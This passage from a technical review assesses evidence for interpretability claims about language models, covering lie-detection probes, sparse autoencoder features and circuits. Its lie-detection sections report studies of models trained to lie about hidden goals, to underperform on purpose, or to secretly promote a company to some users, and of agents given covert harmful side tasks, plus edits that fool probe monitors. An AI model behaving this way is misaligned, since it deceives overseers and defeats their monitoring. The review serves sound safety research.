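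A second test uses shuffled labels. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis and check that performance on held-out data falls to chance. If it doesn't, something in the analysis is inflating the score, such as choosing the best layer on the test data. Shuffling can't expose a probe that learned a template, because it breaks the link between template and label too. (The scrambled labels in Eftekharizadeh's experiments had a different purpose, which was to test an intervention.)

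Control tasks address a related worry, that a powerful probe memorises its inputs. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which examined probes for properties such as parts of speech. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels, but only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is

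$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while another scores 95% and 70%. The second probe is slightly less accurate but far more selective, so its result is better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

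A selective probe may still depend on wording visible in the text, so it needs a text-only baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether activations contain information about who wrote a text, and compares its probes with four baselines under the same cross-validation. Two are classifiers on short sequences of characters or words, one uses 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and one is a probe on the average of the token vectors before any layer has processed them.

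Such baselines can be very strong. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a paper on AI agents with external memory, audited 84 test questions. A word-frequency classifier that saw only the question reached an AUC of 0.80, and knowing which recipe had generated the question was enough to reach 0.97. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, probes beat a word-frequency classifier by a small margin before the model had written its reasoning and by a wide one afterwards. The small early margin is weak evidence that the model had decided before it wrote its reasoning.

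When a probe beats a text baseline, this shows only that it predicts better than that particular baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison, in which probes had to beat two representations of the text from a separate embedding model. A language model computes its activations from the text, so any information a probe finds in them is also in the text in some form, though it may be hard to extract without the model. Another approach is to choose test data in which the wording doesn't give the answer away. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses one set of transcripts in which the model always denies knowing something, and only some of the denials are lies.

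The last test is arithmetic. Suppose a probe catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and that one answer in 10,000 is a lie. A million answers then contain 100 lies, of which the probe catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. The chance that a flagged answer is a lie is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 in 100. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

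This probe could still be useful as a first filter. A flagged answer is about 98 times as likely to be a lie as an average one, and a more demanding check takes much less work on the 10,098 flagged answers than on all one million. But the headline scores don't show how few flagged answers are lies, because neither AUC nor balanced accuracy depends on how common lies are. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it clears, is 99%.

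### Lie detection under new conditions

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested how well lie detectors transfer from prompted to trained lying. They built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. One acted on a belief that the user was female but denied having any information about the user's gender.

They compared two main types of probe. One essentially followed the recipe above, and the other, which they call Did-You-Lie, reads the activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the two probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81. On the model organisms, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, reached 0.82, but the comparison unfairly favours it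 because Cooney and colleagues had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

AUC fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. Both probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the drop came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat responses. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the first type of probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for calibrating the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

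Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* with more training data and larger probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In a typical example, a model gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes or no. Some of their probes are linear, as in the earlier studies, and the largest is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

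The main test involved AI agents working on long computing tasks. In some runs the researchers gave the agent a harmful side task to carry out secretly. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, one type of probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another open model.

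This is strong evidence that probes can transfer from simple conversations to agents. It is weaker evidence that they would catch an agent that developed its own hidden aims, because these agents got theirs from their instructions. The monitors also could not see the agents' reasoning, and blocked requests hurt the performance of those that used leading commercial models. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold on the same honest steps they used for testing, so the false-alarm rate in deployment could be higher. Even at 1% per step, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

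They also returned to seven of the model organisms on which the earlier probes had failed, and added one of their own. Their largest probe had a median AUC of 0.908 for telling false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. A much simpler baseline, which compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully, had a median of 0.913. For these models, then, there was little sign that the probe found anything the output probabilities didn't already reveal.

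The organism they added secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but behaves normally towards users of the free version. The probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly in conversations with business customers (AUC 0.997). In conversations with free users, it caught only 2% of the same denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, testing a model in one context could miss a goal it pursues in another.

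### What counts as a lie

A probe's score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three ways in which an example labelled "deceptive" can be something else. The model may have learned a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice, without trying to make Alice believe anything. It may be playing a character because the prompt describes a fictional scene. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so its false answer is an honest mistake.

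Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. In one family, a model trained to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. For their own organisms, the researchers looked for the belief in tasks that didn't ask about it. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, their own model trained to believe the user was female chose feminine forms such as "allée".

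Checking what a model believes is better than assuming it, but the approach is circular, as Cooney and colleagues themselves point out. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can already detect somehow, and these might not include the most worrying ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training on falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript, so no one has to guess the model's motives. They compared their labels with another language model's and estimate that 0.74% are wrong. The hidden-goal tests still depend on what the model believes. For one model organism trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUC on its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal,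 and the AUC did rise to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but if researchers question the label whenever a probe fails and accept it whenever the probe succeeds, the claim that the probe detects lies becomes very hard to refute. Researchers need to decide what counts as evidence of belief before they see the probe's scores.

### Readable does not mean used

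Even if a probe passes every test so far, the model may not use the direction that the probe reads. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied questions such as how many days there are between March 15 and June 22. They treated the year as a circle and trained a probe to recover each date's position on it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the probe recovered these positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.98) at the layer they tested.

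They then erased the probe's directions from the activations while the model answered, much as Eftekharizadeh erased the cue direction. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, no more than when they removed random directions. Next they used distributed alignment search, a method that finds directions by optimising their effect on the model's answers. Removing four directions found this way, at the same layer, reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%.

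The search selects directions whose removal does damage, so some damage was inevitable. But removing random sets of four directions did almost nothing, and removing the four selected directions hurt performance on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar only about a twelfth as much as on calendar prompts. The selected directions were at an angle of about 88 degrees to the probe's directions, which is also the average angle between two random planes in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Comparing the effects of removal is therefore more informative than measuring the angle. The probe also recovered dates with an $R^2$ of 0.956 in an untrained version of Pythia 1.4B, another small model.

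Removing a probe's direction can leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can recover $y$ from what remains. If the model uses the second copy, its accuracy won't change, even though the model depends on $y$. Jiang found that refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case tested. Most of these cases involved small networks trained on tasks such as tracking brackets.

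Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy as a result, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions instead. The models therefore relied heavily on information that had looked unused.

Fadnavis and colleagues also tried directions from two methods for erasing a concept, again four at a time, and found no effect. Jiang's procedure, by comparison, could remove up to 256 directions from a pretrained model. The calendar result therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on the directions the probe reads, but the model may still use the same information in another form. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), however, removing a truth probe's direction did change the model's behaviour, on 18.1% of statements.

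Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that their finding undermines the use of probes as safety monitors. To support this, they edited the activations so that the part the model uses shifted by 71 days, while the probe's reading stayed within 6 days of the original date. The experiment demonstrates a possible blind spot, but the researchers built the edit using knowledge of both the directions the model uses and those the probe reads. An ordinary monitor needs a signal that correlates with the behaviour in deployment, and such a signal can be reliable without causing it. The finding is much more damaging to the claim that an accurate probe has located the model's mechanism.

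### Explanations that predict new cases

An explanation gains support when it correctly predicts results that weren't used to form it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) discusses a model that translates from English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If one neuron makes the translation masculine and every doctor in the data is a man, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two explanations, because only the second predicts that the neuron will activate.

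Counterfactual simulatability, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do if the input were different. The observer makes predictions with and without the explanation, and the score is how much the explanation improves them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to interpretability tools in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They first needed behaviours with known causes, so they built an automated system, CHIVE, to find them. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

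In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function that returned random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma said one call would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. The names had apparently misled the model.

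Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was at most 15. The "no" edits are hard to rule out at a glance because the agent had considered them promising enough to test.

Karvonen and colleagues put these questions to an observer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also query one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and for observer models from two other companies, and it didn't change after another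 AI model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

The tools affected individual answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the cause or misled the observer. Their outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the observer could already see in the transcript, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

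The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to have such a behaviour leaves concepts in its activations that have no obvious source in the prompt, so an auditor can look for those concepts. Ordinary behaviour often results from a detail of the prompt, such as the name of an input, and in those cases the auditor has no such concept to find.

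The study doesn't show that the tools are useless. The observer could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the observer was supposed to predict. This ruled out methods such as activation patching. Nobody knows how many of the questions an ideal tool could have answered. The behaviours were also mostly simple, and anyone with access to the model could have tested the edits directly, whereas interpretability matters most where direct testing is impossible.

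The result still matters for how developers use these tools. Anthropic's published safety assessments have included statements that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the action as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive. They also note that most of these case studies don't compare the tool with someone reading the transcript, so we don't know how much the tool adds.

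Successful prediction doesn't require access to a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially, including on types of prompt that were absent from training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the model trained on data about itself. They evidently learned how the target behaves from the training data, without needing introspection.

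Counterfactual simulatability, meaning that an explanation lets people predict how a model will behave on changed inputs, can't establish a mechanism by itself. For example, the explanation "the names misled Gemma" lets people predict what renaming will do, but doesn't identify which components caused the error. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism should also make predictions based on it, preferably about networks they haven't examined.

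Bugaud ran a test of this kind on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's internal state that do not vary with the input. Bugaud fixed the prediction rule in advance and applied it blind to 300 new networks, achieving an AUC of 0.97. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of the rule's positive predictions were correct, and it identified 92.0% of the positive cases.

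A rule can predict this well on new networks even if it only tracks something that accompanies the mechanism. Bugaud therefore also altered the networks' weights, with controls for other effects of the edit, and the hypothesised mechanism broke in all 393 cases. Few groups could train 300 large language models to test a rule on new networks, so tests on those models will mostly have to use new inputs instead.

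## Claims that a feature stands for a concept

Google DeepMind has published a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In one of them, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, so a researcher might label it "starts with S". A label like this implies four claims, which can fail separately:

- The feature is active when the concept is present.
- The feature is inactive when the concept is absent.
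- Changing the feature's value changes the model's output in the way the label suggests.
- The network itself uses the feature's direction as a single unit.

Saying that a feature stands for a concept can mean four things. The first is that the feature is active when the concept is present, which is measured by recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. The second is that the feature is active only when the concept is present, which is measured by precision, the share of the feature's activations on which the concept is present. The third is that the feature affects the model's output in a way that fits the concept, and testing this takes an intervention. The fourth is that the model itself uses the feature as a unit. This is the hardest to test, because an autoencoder only learns to reconstruct activations and may do so with directions that no later layer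 uses as a unit. The same four claims apply to a labelled neuron, though researchers disagree about how interpretable neurons are.

### How features get their labels

An autoencoder computes the feature strengths $z$ from an activation vector $h$, and then a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Each feature $j$ has two vectors. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its decoder vector $d_j$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. The two can point in quite different directions.

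Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The standard design, ReLU, penalises the total strength of the active features. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features for each activation vector, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some vectors get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains small lists of features nested inside larger ones.

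These lists often contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to label them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 test passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it guess which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score, and random guessing gives 0.5.

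Simulation scoring and fuzzing are other ways to score a label. In simulation scoring, the second model uses the label to predict the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Fuzzing requires less compute. The second model is given a passage with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active.

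Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a low score can mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or just that the label is bad. A high score can also mislead, because half of the test passages activate the feature, while far fewer do in ordinary text. Most ordinary passages that fit the label may therefore not activate the feature, just as most answers that an accurate lie detector flags can be honest when lies are rare. The test is also poor at finding passages that contain the concept but do not activate the feature. If the concept is rare, 50 random passages that do not activate the feature will hardly ever contain it.

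Looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly has the same weakness. These examples don't show what activates it weakly, and no collection of active examples can show where the feature fails to activate even though the concept is present.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared autoencoder features with probes trained to read a word's first letter from Gemma's activations. Feature 6510 detected words beginning with "s" fairly well overall, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short". A different feature, 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead.

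The decoder vector of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity, but feature 1085 is about five times as strong when active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

To see whether this mattered, Chanin and colleagues had the model name the first letter of "short" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. Ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector before ablating it, so the feature had absorbed the information about the first letter. Feature 6510 therefore misses cases that its label covers, and the label of feature 1085 omits this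 effect.

Absorption results from the training objective. Let $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$ be two directions of length 1 at right angles, and suppose the model's activation on "short" is $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. But if the second feature's decoder vector points along $(f_S + f_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone, at strength $\sqrt 2$, rebuilds the activation perfectly, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty for words such as "snake" is the same either way, so absorption lowers the total loss.

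Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one occurred only in the presence of another.

They also measured how common absorption is in language models. They looked for words whose first letter the probe read correctly but on which every feature for that letter was silent. If ablation showed that one other feature clearly dominated the model's answer, and that feature's decoder vector had a component along the probe direction, they counted the word as absorbed:

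$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and fewer of them active at once. Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting fixed both. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later position.

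First letters are a convenient test because the correct answer is always known, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a newer design, still uses them. But nobody has a comparable list of all the cases that a "deception" feature should cover. If such a feature does not activate, the model may be honest, or a more specific feature may have absorbed that kind of deception. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend that auditors check a feature's recall and then use interventions to test whether absorption explains the cases it misses.

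### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Because of absorption, a feature with a good label can be wrong in particular cases. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores show that an autoencoder has learned real features at all. They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true directions. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions at varying strengths. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true direction as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

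In one version of the data, every direction was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

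Rebuilding activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Very rare directions contribute little to the variance, which partly explains the second result. It doesn't explain the first, where all directions were equally common. TopK solved the first task, so it was possible, and TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

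Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues built negative controls. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with one part set to random values. In one version the decoder vectors never changed, and in another they could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's vectors never changed, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature.

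Two of the measures need explaining. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Causal editing copies feature values from one run to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features:

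| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the frozen version scores 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best frozen version for each measure, and no single frozen version came close on all three measures. The one with the best probing score did much worse at editing, and the one with the best editing score lost 0.06 on probing, where guessing alone gives 0.5.

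In wider tests across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained autoencoders also did significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The frozen versions came surprisingly close to the trained ones but did not match them overall.

Noise in the measures makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeatedly evaluated the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold for a reliable difference between two single runs was 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained and frozen versions. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs and still found no significant difference in that comparison. But a noisy test that finds no difference is poor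 evidence that two autoencoders are equally good. A newer version of the probing test would make a better comparison, because it uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and has a threshold of only 0.004. For interpretability scores, Chanin's threshold was 0.016, which suggests that the 0.03 gap in those scores may be real.

Some popular measures have worse problems than noise. Chanin found that on two of them, both based on ablating the features associated with a concept, an autoencoder's score could fall the longer it trained. On synthetic data, a perfect set of features scored lower on one of these two measures than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders did.

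The frozen versions were also only partly random, because the parts that weren't frozen could still learn. When the decoder was fixed, for instance, training still determined which passages activated each feature, which is what the interpretability score measures. The researchers also drew the random vectors in that version to match the overall spread of real activations.

The nearly frozen decoder had even more freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a limit of 0.8 gives it practically no chance of containing a vector close to any particular true feature. But a vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The nearly frozen decoder could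 therefore have learned a large part of many real features, which may be why it did so well at editing. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced its editing score only to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a chosen direction. With the decoder completely frozen, the score was 0.55.

TopK did well on synthetic data, but on real activations its frozen versions were also competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. They may be right, but they also argue that these measures can't show whether an autoencoder has found real features. If so, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

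The experiments show that good scores on these measures are insufficient evidence for a feature claim, but not that trained features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not judging sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the frozen versions and report the difference in scores on each measure.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

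Another control is to train the autoencoder on a language model with randomised weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

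In many settings, particularly with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. A further control replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Without this change, a random network receives the same vector each time a token appears, so its activations keep some of the structure of the text, and an autoencoder can find features in that structure.

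Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the kind of feature. They measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models it generally stayed lower. High entropy is not enough to show abstraction, though, because the features from the noise control had high entropy as well.

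Defenders of sparse autoencoders largely blamed the scoring. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter explained that single-token features are the easiest to label, since "active on this token" describes them simply and accurately. Random networks have plenty of these features, which raises their average score. The discussion also quoted a similar control from Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, in 2023. Anthropic's researchers had trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, but they could make little sense of the others.

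This defends the features well but not the scores. Heap and colleagues agree that trained models have more complex features, and say only that a high average score doesn't show this. A paper that relies on interpretability scores should therefore report the same scores for a randomised model, and state how many of its features respond to just one token.

### Whether features recur across training runs

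If an autoencoder finds the units that a network uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

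Only 42% of the features were shared for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones, which makes it harder to argue that TopK's success on synthetic data means it finds the true features of real models.

Shared features tended to have better interpretability scores, but some unshared features also scored well. One, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87, but its closest match in the second autoencoder responded to groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who saw only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the label.

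Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because GPT-2 is a much smaller model, the autoencoders had only 16,384 features, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched decoder vectors alone.

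Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because the unstable features were active less often. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Taken together, however, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. Each run seems to divide that region into features differently. If so, a claim about the region could be correct even though a claim about one of its features depends on the random seed.

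More training data makes features more reproducible, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even at 5 million, reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close to the reference's, so two autoencoders can get similar scores when few of their features closely match.

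Researchers who name a feature should check that it reappears in other runs, but reappearance doesn't prove that the network uses it as a unit. The training objective favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run, so the same mistake can recur. A feature can also recur because it reflects a regularity in the text, such as a common word, even if the network doesn't use that regularity.

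## Claims that a circuit produces a behaviour

A feature claim is about one direction or neuron, but most behaviours depend on many components working together. To identify which ones, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge connects two nodes when one uses the other's output. A circuit is a subgraph (a subset of these nodes and edges) that researchers claim produces the behaviour.

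Saying that a circuit produces a behaviour implies that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone and that the network can't produce it without the circuit. To test either implication, researchers have to switch off part of the network, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

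A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, with three main groups doing most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They pick up this signal and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
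- Name movers also act at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeat. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over if the regular ones are missing.

The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends directly to another. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the output, and the score fell sharply for three late heads, the name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, found the four S-inhibition heads, and repeated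 the search one step further back.

They also tested what the heads at that earlier step pass on. Patching in outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position lowered the score by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position lowered it by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is.

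The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors if the model relied on spotting repeated names. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

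The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they tested the heads, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m(C)$ be the average score when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and everything else is ablated. Let $m(M)$ be the score of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated, and $m(\bar C)$ the score with only the circuit ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

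$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

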